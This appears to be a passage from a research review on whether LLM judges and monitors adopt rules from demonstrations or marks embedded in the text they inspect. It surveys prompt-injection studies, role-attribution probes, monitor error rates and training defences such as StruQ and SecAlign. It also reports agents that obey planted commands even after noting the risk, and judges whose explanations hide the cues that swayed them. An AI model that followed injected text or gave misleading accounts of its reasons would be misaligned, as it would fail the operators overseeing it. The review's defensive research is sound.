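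Two more studies from this autumn examine the internal workings of judges, though for other purposes. *Beyond Scores* (2026) studies models that rate summaries and finds that in Themis, a judge built on Llama-3-8B, a narrow band of heads in layers 10 and 11 of 32 largely determined how the rating responded to altered text. Some of these heads moved the rating towards the one given to the altered text and others kept it from changing, much like Wang's supporting and opposing heads. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows that activations just before the verdict predict whether four judges will change their choice when the two candidates swap places, but it does not establish that the judges use that information.

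None of these studies examines demonstrations inside the inspected text, and no published work seems to trace a judge's task representation back to them. Existing methods could be used to do so. An experimenter could run the tutor's judge once with marks for politeness and once with marks for correctness, then transplant the outputs of the function-vector heads at the verdict position from one run to the other. If the verdict changed with them, those heads would carry the override. Blocking attention only to the marks would show whether the information comes directly from them or through other tokens.

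The experimenter could also place the same marked replies among the operator's examples and compare the resulting vectors. If the network builds the same vector with the same strength in both places, it is treating the teacher's marks as if they were the operator's.

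## How models tell whose text they are reading

If a judge builds the same task vector from the teacher's marks as from its operator's examples, it may have mistaken the marks for the operator's text or for its own earlier verdicts. It may also have correctly identified them as part of the document and picked up the rule anyway. In both cases, the polite tutor's judge answers "yes" to the two sixths, and the experimenter measures the same Δ.

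In earlier experiments, researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and the output hardly changed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that the model might not have registered the move, or might have registered it and ignored the ranking of roles. Correct answers are ambiguous too. A judge that answers "no" may be keeping the document apart from its instructions, or it may have learned from similar transcripts in training to disregard that one pattern, which would not protect it from an unfamiliar one.

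Marking the document more clearly could help a judge that misidentifies the source of the text, but would do little for one that identifies it correctly and still follows the examples. In the Bayesian account, the first judge's error raises ρ, the probability that the examples bear on its own task. The second judge's activations contain the information that should keep ρ low, but its verdict does not depend on that information.

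One way to find out whose text a model takes a passage to be is to ask it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B about tool messages in which some of the text impersonated a user. The models misattributed the passages that had changed their behaviour and correctly attributed the rest, which suggests that those passages worked because the models mistook them for the user's text. But text in the conversation can also influence the model's answer, and identifying the source of a passage is a different task from giving a verdict. Examining the model's activations avoids both problems.

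### Building a role probe

Ye and colleagues' role probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary chats are poor training data for these probes because user messages carry user tags but also sound like questions and requests. A probe could learn to recognize that style and ignore the tags.

The researchers therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in five different sets of tags, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The words were the same in all five versions, so the classifier could learn only the mark that the tags leave on the activations. For a token with activation vector h, the probe at a given layer computes

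P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + c_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + c_s),

where training sets the vector w_r and the constant c_r for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe sees the activations of the words inside the tags but never those of the tags themselves. Some chat formats push the assistant's text further along the sequence, so the researchers added filler to the other versions to keep the positions equal. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

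Ye and colleagues tested the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The probe gave the model's reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, averaged over its tokens. This average was 83 per cent when they removed every tag and 85 per cent when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. With the user tags, the probe gave the same reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The probe was responding to the text's style, even though it had learned only the effect of tags.

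### Style against tags

The larger test used 200 conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote new assistant replies so that the probe would measure how the model reads text in its own style. The researchers then put the whole conversation inside tool tags, which are meant for text returned by a program such as a web search. Each entry below is the average probability that the probe gave to the role the text resembled.

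| Model | User-style text, user tags | User-style text, tool tags | Assistant-style text, assistant tags | Assistant-style text, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Under tool tags, user-style text kept a "user" reading of 76 to 88 per cent, and assistant-style text kept an "assistant" reading of 85 to 98 per cent. These figures would be near zero if the tags determined the reading.

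A conversation wrapped in tool tags closely resembles a chat transcript that an operator gives to a judge, which makes the result relevant here but harder to interpret. A judge has to track who said what in the transcript, so its activations should correctly encode that an assistant wrote the tutor's replies. The probe may be detecting this information about a quoted speaker rather than a belief that the judge itself wrote the words. Training the probe on neutral text controls what it learns from, but something else could still activate the same direction later.

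Whether a token reads as system text depends more on its position than on its tag, at least in gpt-oss-20b, the only model on which Ye and colleagues tested this. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. Untagged text at the very start got a "system" reading of nearly 100 per cent, and the reading fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt got about 5 per cent. This fits with evidence that fine-tuning can teach models positional shortcuts, which Wang et al. (2025) try to correct in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. A model may therefore not recognise the last criteria in an operator's long rubric as system instructions.

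Ye and colleagues also used 160 prompts whose system and user messages gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the "system" reading to the "user" reading predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

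### Do the tags register at all?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that many models do register role tags. They placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the activations of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activations for text in the assistant message differed clearly from those for the same text in the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were their own, and no model without this difference in activations could do so.

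Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these models. At each layer, they found eight directions that distinguished the model's own messages, and replaced the values along them with the values from the same text in a user message. The models then identified their own messages as theirs at most 7 per cent of the time. The edit also changed how the models played a guessing game where the right move depended on who wrote a message, so they use the mark even when nobody asks about authorship.

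Since gpt-oss-20b appears in both studies, differences between models can't explain the contrast. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the wording was the same in every role, so the tag was the only evidence of the source. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the tag and the style disagreed, and the tag lowered the "user" reading by only 3 to 12 points. Models seem to treat a tag as weak evidence of the source.

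Edelman and colleagues' explanation is that the tags, layout and style all indicate the same role in ordinary training conversations, so a model can predict well by relying on any of them.

Models rely on these cues to different degrees. Edelman and colleagues asked several models whether a given snippet came from a tool result, sometimes adding misleading content around it or misleading formatting. Gemini 3.6 Flash was often misled by formatting but almost never by content. GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often than by formatting alone. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between a policy sent first in the system message and later lines. Every Qwen model followed the later lines in most conflicts, while gpt-oss, when it acted, followed the policy in most of them. An operator therefore can't assume that the style effect in Ye and colleagues' four models will be equally strong in another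 judge.

### Prediction and cause

A role reading matters for judges only if behaviour depends on it. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b, working as an agent, summarised a web page containing a planted command. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The agent carried out the command in 2 per cent of trials in the group where the command's "user" reading was lowest, and in 70 per cent of trials in the group where it was highest. The researchers took the reading before the model generated anything.

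Some of the surrounding text stated where the command came from, and those statements might have affected success other than through the "user" reading. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the stated role. The "user" reading still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). By that estimate, a reading 10 points higher multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

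Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* provides a partly independent check on two newer models, using probes for "system" instead of "user". On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the probe separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.63 for failed attacks. The difference was much smaller on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, at 0.80 against 0.76. A measure of how much the final token attends to the untrusted text identified successful attacks better on both models, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. How much a model draws on a passage may therefore be a better indicator of a successful attack than the role the model assigns to that passage.

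These results don't prove that the role reading causes the behaviour. In August, Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, published a replication on the forum LessWrong using gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests. Its main results went the same way as the original ones. Mogford then tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. This changed the role reading but not the behaviour. However, a direction built specifically to change compliance also had very little effect, so the method was too weak to show whether the role reading causes the behaviour.

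Replacing the activations of a whole passage cut the success rate from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford found two signs that the role reading may only accompany the real cause. About 95 per cent of the difference in activations between more and less successful versions of a passage lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe stopped predicting success when style was held constant.

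One of Ye's team replied that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the role and was never meant to be the cause. The causal argument rests on the 1,000 trials, where only the command's surroundings changed. The author compares this to the method of instrumental variables in economics, where researchers study a cause they can't control by using something that shifts it. This method requires the surroundings to affect behaviour only through the perceived role. The author argues that any other route would have to be part of role identity. That is plausible for a command, but surroundings can also make a passage look relevant to the current task without changing who seems to have written it. With a teacher's marks, the question is which of these two effects the surroundings have.

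### Acting on text whose source is clear

Evidence for the other failure also comes mostly from agents. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained a planted command. On eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in settings unlike those they were trained on. The agents often obeyed the commands anyway. In 47 per cent of the 634 Qwen3-8B turns where the probe correctly detected a command, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

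When a probe's detection triggered a short warning in the model's reasoning, the success rate of attacks fell from 47 to 3 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 35 per cent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The models could evidently avoid following the commands once warned. But the probes detect suspicious commands rather than identify who wrote a passage, so they might not respond to a page of marks that contains no command.

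Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of its conflicts with the user. A probe of the model's activations predicted which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy, against 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type and style of the instructions. This does not show that the model recognised the source of each instruction, since activations can reveal the coming decision whatever it is based on. The model's behaviour is more useful evidence. It followed the system's instruction 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first instruction when both were in one user message. Moving the instruction to the system message therefore had an effect, but it reduced the instruction's authority. The break between messages could be responsible, as in Laddha and colleagues' experiments.

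Judges often receive their instructions and the content they inspect in a single user message, so role tags cannot separate the two. In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues studied this situation by giving models the same sum either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. They trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the test data reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in the training data. Length, punctuation and other surface features gave an AUROC of 0.51.

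So these small, older models represent the distinction between instruction and data, but that doesn't mean they use it. Yu and colleagues edited Qwen along the direction that separates the two. Edits at layers up to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, even though the distinction was already readable there. Edits at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. Both prompts were genuine requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, so the direction must encode more than the difference between instruction and data. In attacks on agents, editing along this direction left the attack success rate near its baseline of 35 per cent, while editing along a direction derived from previous successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21 per cent.

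### Whose verdicts are the teacher's marks?

Ye and colleagues studied commands and text that resembles a model's reasoning. No published work seems to report role readings for demonstrations inside a judged document, so applying their result to judges is a hypothesis. A question with a verdict beside it resembles one of the judge's own earlier turns. If the judge reads it partly as one, ρ should rise, and the verdicts could gain the kind of influence that the assistant's scripted answers had in Camassa and Shiller's conversations.

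The strongest support for this is that assistant-style text kept most of its "assistant" reading under tool tags. Longer transcripts might make the problem worse. In gpt-oss-20b, the "reasoning" reading of passages that imitated the model's reasoning started low and rose as the passage went on. If ρ rose in the same way over a long transcript, the limit on the marks' influence, 1/(1 − ρ), would rise too, from 10 at ρ = 0.9 to 100 at ρ = 0.99.

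A teacher's "yes", however, is a single word with almost no style, so a written verdict with reasons would probably get a higher "assistant" reading. The probe's percentages are also not values of ρ, because a judge could recognise a passage as assistant text and still treat it as unrelated to its task.

Knowing whose text it is reading may also protect a judge less from demonstrations than from commands. Whether a model should obey a command depends on who gave it, but the model can learn a pattern from anyone's text. The attention heads that infer a task from examples form during pretraining, before the model learns its chat tags, and seem to change little afterwards, so they may work the same way whoever wrote the examples. When a teacher's marks in the data sway a judge, it seems at least as likely that the judge learned from text it attributed correctly as that it mistook whose text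 it was.

A probe measurement could help decide between them. The experimenter would put the same eight marked replies in three places: the judge's own earlier turns, the operator's examples, and the document. The probe should read only the marks, because an AI tutor's replies will probably look like assistant text wherever they are. Within the document, the marks could range in form from something like a teacher's margin notes to something like the judge's usual output, while following the same rule. The hypothesis predicts that forms with a higher "assistant" reading will also have a larger Δ, and that the relation will hold among marks of the same form.

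The choice of model and probe matters. In a write-up of their paper from June, Ye and colleagues say that linear probes could separate user from assistant text in every model they tried, but could separate reasoning in fewer. A linear probe could miss a role that a model represents in a more complicated way. Edelman and colleagues detected roles much more reliably by training on whole conversations filled with random tokens, so their version would be the better choice. Prompt length and position must also stay equal across conditions. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, a classifier given only four simple numbers, including the change in prompt length, scored perfectly in some settings.

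The experimenter could also test causation with Li and colleagues' edit. In gpt-oss-20b, the experimenter would replace the source mark on the teacher's "yes" and "no" with the one those words carry in an ordinary user message, and make random edits of equal size for comparison. If Δ falls only after the targeted edit, the judge had been mistaking the teacher's words for its own verdicts. If the probe already classifies those words as document text and Δ is still large, the judge is learning from the examples despite having identified their source, and clearer tags alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

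## How far judges follow their instructions, their examples and their prior beliefs

Even when a judge correctly identifies the source of every passage, its verdict depends on the operator's instruction, the examples in the prompt and its prior belief from training. The crossover formula combines the instruction and the prior belief in one constant, b. This section separates them because a judge that doesn't follow a teacher's marks may be following the operator's instruction, or it might have given the same verdict without any instruction.

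Take an item on which the demonstrated rule and the instructed rule give different verdicts. Let s be the strength of the instruction. Let π be the pull of the prior belief, positive if it favours the demonstrated rule's verdict and negative if it favours the instructed one. Then b = π − s, and

log odds = π − s + γN^(1−α), and N* = ((s − π)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values s = 4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a judge with no prior belief reaches its crossover at 16 examples. A belief of strength 2 on the instruction's side moves the crossover to 36, and the same belief on the examples' side moves it to 4. If the belief against the instruction is stronger than the instruction, the judge goes wrong even with no examples. This is a failure to follow instructions but not an override, because removing the marks would not change the verdict. Nobody has fitted this version of the formula to a judge,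 and the three influences may not simply add up. It still helps in comparing studies that each vary only one or two of them.

### Examples that the operator supplies

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o rate answers to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. When it rated the same answers twice without examples, nearly half of the ratings differed. They then added rated answers to other problems to the prompt, each with a written reason for the rating. The two runs agreed more often as examples were added, until the gain levelled off at around 256. Adding questions and answers without ratings made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the ratings and reasons rather than the longer prompt.

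The examples were unlikely to conflict with GPT-4o's prior belief, because GPT-4o had written their ratings and reasons in earlier runs. Agreement between two runs also does not show that either is right. Song and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o compare explanations written with and without examples, and it preferred those written with examples. They did not check the ratings against the problems' known solutions.

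*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) does have correct answers to compare with. It contains 1,505 responses with some form of misbehaviour, such as insecure code or a wrong answer adopted from a user's hint, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave four monitors a few labelled examples before the response to be judged.

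| Monitor | Misbehaviour missed, no examples | Misbehaviour missed, with examples | False alarms, no examples | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 18% | 32% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 30% | 39% | 29% |

With the examples, GPT-4o-mini missed half as much misbehaviour, but its false alarm rate rose by almost as many percentage points as its miss rate fell. DeepSeek-V3 missed more and raised fewer false alarms, again with little overall gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly shifts the balance between the two errors. Their conclusion fits these two monitors better than the others, since Qwen3-14B improved outright and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse overall.

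Operator examples can therefore change verdicts substantially without teaching a judge a better rule. GPT-4o-mini became more likely to report a problem, whether or not there was one. A teacher's marks could have the same effect on a judge of tutors, so the counterfactual test needs a run with shuffled marks.

### Instructions and what the judge already believes

Detailed instructions often change judges' scores less than one might expect. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a 2025 conference paper by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared judges' scores with human scores on 34 criteria from eight datasets. The first prompt asked only about quality, the second named the criterion, and the third also defined it and described what earned each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores was 0.414 with the first prompt, 0.468 with the second and 0.469 with the third. From the second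 prompt to the third, the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for the smaller Llama 3 8B but fell from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium.

The researchers also scored each text without giving the model instructions, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text. On criteria about the writing itself, such as fluency and readability, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for judges that received a prompt. Much of a model's success at judging writing seems to come from what it has learned about ordinary good writing.

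When a rubric barely improves a judge's agreement with human scores, the judge may be ignoring the rubric, or its prior beliefs may already match it. Correlation with human scores cannot distinguish these explanations if the humans, the rubric and the model's training all favour the same answers. Distinguishing them requires an instruction that differs from the judge's prior beliefs.

Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" for 13 judges released between 2024 and March 2026. The judges were about as accurate with an ordinary definition as with none. The researchers then tried two unusual definitions. The first classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The second classed even neutral information on any of five sensitive topics as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. The new definitions required changes to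 more than 15 per cent of the verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5 per cent.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" were partly why the judges resisted changing their verdicts. When Alloula and colleagues replaced them with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, while keeping the same categories, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. For the first definition, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rose from 57.5 to 68.1 per cent. But for the second, on prompts shown together with a chatbot's reply, it fell from 68.4 to 49.4 per cent, about chance.

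New information about the text had a similarly uneven effect. Alloula and colleagues wrote short explanations of slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the judges had probably not seen in training. These explanations raised the judges' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 0.06. Explanations of regional terms in the multilingual prompts did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on prompts containing rare words, as a Bayesian account predicts, because evidence should count for more where the prior belief is weak.

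These explanations contained no verdicts, so they don't show that a judge would ignore irrelevant marks. An operator can't infer one kind of responsiveness from another. Judges that adapted to one unusual definition tended to adapt to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). However, neither adaptability nor responsiveness to new information was reliably correlated with accuracy.

### When the reference answer is wrong

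Many judges grade an answer against a reference answer that the operator supplies. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when that reference contradicts the judge's knowledge. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the researchers replaced the reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name taken from another question, and wrote a candidate answer naming Bing Russell. A judge that follows its instructions should mark that candidate correct and one naming Shere Khan incorrect.

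The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the wrong reference on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacements came at random from other questions.

| Judge | Candidate repeats the wrong reference | Candidate gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 92.7% | 24.0% |

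GPT-4o rejected most candidates of both kinds, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, accepted most candidates of both kinds, as if meeting either condition were enough. Both models follow the reference only about half the time when averaged over the two columns, but they make opposite errors.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is general, but it had little effect on GPT-5, their newest judge. Across four datasets and two ways of choosing the wrong reference, GPT-5's accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower than with the original references, while GPT-4o's was as much as 48.7 points lower.

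Several results point to prior belief as the cause. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the altered reference was the judge's own answer. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Random replacements, which often made no sense as answers, also caused larger losses than plausible ones.

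The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o follow the reference. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss by 9 to 15 points for random replacements, but by less than 2 points for plausible ones. Adding examples of grading against altered references changed the loss by less than 5 points in either direction, so here a clear instruction did more to counter the model's prior belief than the operator's own examples did.

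Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for plausible replacements on all four datasets, but on SciQ it raised the loss for random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o cited its own knowledge against the reference. Reasoning helped models follow their instructions in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, but it can also lead a judge to argue that its instructions must contain a mistake.

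That argument has some merit when the reference is Bing Russell, since a human marker would probably suspect a clerical error and ask. A reference also differs from a teacher's mark because it answers one question and does not demonstrate a rule for others. The experiment shows that a judge may reject what its operator explicitly supplies, which makes it less likely that the judge would accept whatever a stranger left in a file. The experiment does not show how the judge would treat sixteen marks that agree with one another.

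### Earlier scores

A single earlier score can change a judge's verdict without redefining the task. In the August 2026 anchoring study mentioned earlier, Kapetanovic and colleagues had LLM judges rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included no notes about the text, a second labeled it a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Compared with no notes, the full notes lowered the average rating by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

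The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the digit "5" a probability of 0.93 without notes and almost zero with them, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its rating rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. Each probe used only one text, so the results do not show how often a judge reacts to the number itself and how often to the presence of a bad review. The full notes also contained an attempt number, which the study did not test separately.

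A second experiment shows more clearly that the judge kept to its assigned task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 company messages into three compliance categories, with and without a note giving a wrong category that the researchers had chosen at random for each message. The note lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent and raised agreement with the wrong category by almost as much, from 11.4 to 18.7 per cent. Since the suggestions followed no rule, the judge was adopting the suggested answers for individual messages rather than a new rule.

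The response is partly reasonable, since the researchers presented the notes as genuine and a low score from a real reviewer is evidence of low quality. A warning to disregard the notes removed the average loss of accuracy on the company messages. On the summary, the same warning stopped the rating from varying with the earlier score, but the overall drop was slightly larger with the warning (0.46 points) than without it (0.43). An operator who relies on a warning should therefore check whether verdicts change when the notes are removed, as well as when the scores in them change.

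Other parts of a prompt can also influence a judge. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that scores shift with the order of the rubric, the labels used for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added cues about a text's source, date or social context to comparisons between two answers. Judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue in their explanations, so the explanations are a poor guide to what influenced the verdict.

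### Where the marks should matter most

Camassa and Shiller's models stopped following an instruction after a few contrary answers, while these judges kept their prior beliefs. The findings are compatible because training gives a model no reason to prefer "USA" to "EU", but strong reasons to prefer the true answer to a science question and the usual meaning of "unsafe". If strong beliefs are hard to change with either instructions or examples, the marks in a document should have the most influence where the operator's criterion is arbitrary or unfamiliar.

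The larger effect of neutral labels supports this, as do the results on rare words, famous names and changing facts. So does Murugadoss and colleagues' finding that the full rubric helped most with unusual criteria, such as how surprising a story is. On one of their two story datasets, correlation with human scores rose from 0.273 with the criterion's name to 0.340 with the rubric, and on the other it rose from 0.262 to 0.318.

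But most of this evidence concerns instructions and added information. A weak belief leaves a judge more open to both its operator and the teacher. Which of them prevails then depends on s and γ, and none of these studies measures both. Override therefore depends on whether the belief agrees with the operator or the teacher, as well as on how strong it is. The polite tutor's judge has a belief about the sum that agrees with its instruction, and beliefs about facts that never change seem especially resistant.

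The worst case is an instruction that contradicts the judge's prior belief when the marks agree with that belief. The school that defines "correct" as "right, with the working shown" could face this if a teacher has marked the transcript for ordinary correctness. In the invented example, this conflict lowers the crossover from 16 marks to 4. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that some judges would apply the usual meaning even without the marks, so the unmarked run is essential here.

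If the criterion is vague, such as "good", the marks would probably have a large influence too, but following them would not count as an override. None of these studies compares clear and vague instructions against the same contrary examples.

Several results do not fit the idea that strong beliefs resist everything:

- Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most then correctly called genuinely harmful requests safe, although the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 per cent of the verdicts wrong. The researchers describe this rule as unrelated to the judges' beliefs about safety, but calling a harmful request safe plainly contradicts them. A simple rule may overcome a belief that a complicated one leaves in place.
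- GPT-5 presumably knows at least as much science as GPT-4o, yet it followed the wrong references almost every time. Strong knowledge does not prevent a judge from following its instructions.
- In the comparison of rubrics, the correlation for harmlessness rose from 0.749 to 0.928 with the full rubric, although developers train models heavily on that criterion. For metacognition, a much less familiar one, it fell from 0.436 to 0.330.
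- Earlier scores lowered ratings of factual answers by 0.34 points on average and of creative writing by 0.28. If knowledge of the facts protected a judge, the factual answers should have moved less.

Prior belief therefore predicts some of the differences between tasks, but the differences between judges are at least as large, so an operator would have to test the specific judge and criterion they plan to use together.

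There is very little direct evidence on demonstrations inside the content a judge inspects. Attack studies show that such content can change a verdict, but a changed verdict alone does not show whether the judge adopted a new rule. The nearest controlled test appears to be *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), released in November. It places one or four worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the true answer, a generated answer and a yes-or-no verdict. In the sets of four, a quarter, half or three quarters of the verdicts are "yes", and the order of the examples stays fixed. Because the examples also affect the answers that the judge then assesses, the study includes a control that keeps those answers the same.

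The study describes the resulting bias as "directional, not symmetric", meaning that examples leaning towards "yes" and examples leaning towards "no" do not have equal and opposite effects. But the operator supplies these examples, and the experiment varies the proportion of "yes" answers, not the rule behind them. In the tutor's transcript, half of the marks are "yes" under either rule, and the marks are inside the text that the judge has to assess. No published experiment on a judge seems to combine those two conditions.

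## Training models to treat inspected text as data

A well-trained judge would learn from examples in its task specification, but only describe or assess the same examples when they appear in inspected content. To define this goal using the counterfactual test, let Δ_content be the test's original Δ, with the marked replies in the transcript, and let Δ_spec be the same quantity with those replies among the operator's examples. Δ_content should be near zero if the instruction determines the verdict, but Δ_spec should be large if the operator relies on examples to show what counts as a good reply.

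A model that ignored every example would pass a test of Δ_content but fail one of Δ_spec. The judge should also be able to say which rule the teacher followed if the operator asks. Training therefore has to preserve the judge's ability to infer a rule from examples while changing when it applies that rule.

No published work seems to have trained a judge with this goal. The closest methods train models to ignore instructions planted in data.

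### Ranked instructions and separate channels

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools. They placed compatible instructions, such as "write a poem" and "use Spanish", at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if they had come in a single request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

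Judging is what "The Instruction Hierarchy" calls a closed-domain task, in which the developer fixes the task and nothing in the text should change it. To produce correct answers for training, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where it still obeyed a planted instruction, then trained on the remaining answers without the extra message. The trained model should behave as if the message were always there.

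Training on the hierarchy data raised robustness by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack absent from that data. The model's general ability was comparable to that of a model trained without the data. It followed harmless lower-ranking instructions almost as often as before, but did worse on two sets of harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separated the prompt from the data more strictly. Their software marks the two parts with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. They then fine-tuned a model on three kinds of samples. Half were ordinary. In a quarter, the data also contained an instruction from another sample, and in the last quarter it contained both such an instruction and a made-up reply to the original request. Samples that had no data stayed unchanged. The correct answer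 y_w always responded to the instruction in the prompt, and training minimised −log p(y_w | x), where x is the whole input.

Hand-written attacks then succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on two open models, Llama and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. The strongest automated attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent. To measure usefulness, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of an older model. Llama's win rate was 67.2 per cent without the defence and 67.6 per cent with it, while Mistral's fell from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent.

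Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no training, in which the prompt includes one worked example of ignoring a planted instruction. This cut the success rate of a strong hand-written attack from 96 to 48 per cent. Structured training cut it to zero, but the example's partial success is another reason not to suppress learning from the operator's examples.

### Preferring one answer to another

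The StruQ loss raises the probability of the right answer without specifying which wrong answer the model should avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added that information. Each of their training samples has an input x with a planted instruction, a preferred answer y_w that responds to the operator, and a rejected answer y_l that responds to the planted instruction. Both answers come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to label them. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

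−log σ(βm), where m = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

SecAlign reduced the highest success rate of automated attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 97 to 8 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under StruQ. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 89 to 1 per cent, compared with 27 per cent under StruQ. SecAlign did not reduce either model's usefulness score, whereas StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points.

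This advantage may be smaller for a judge. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can write so many texts that making one more probable barely affects the probability of another. They add that classifiers, which choose among a few classes, do not have this problem. A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" is close to a classifier, because raising the probability of "no" lowers the probability of "yes".

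### Three methods from 2026

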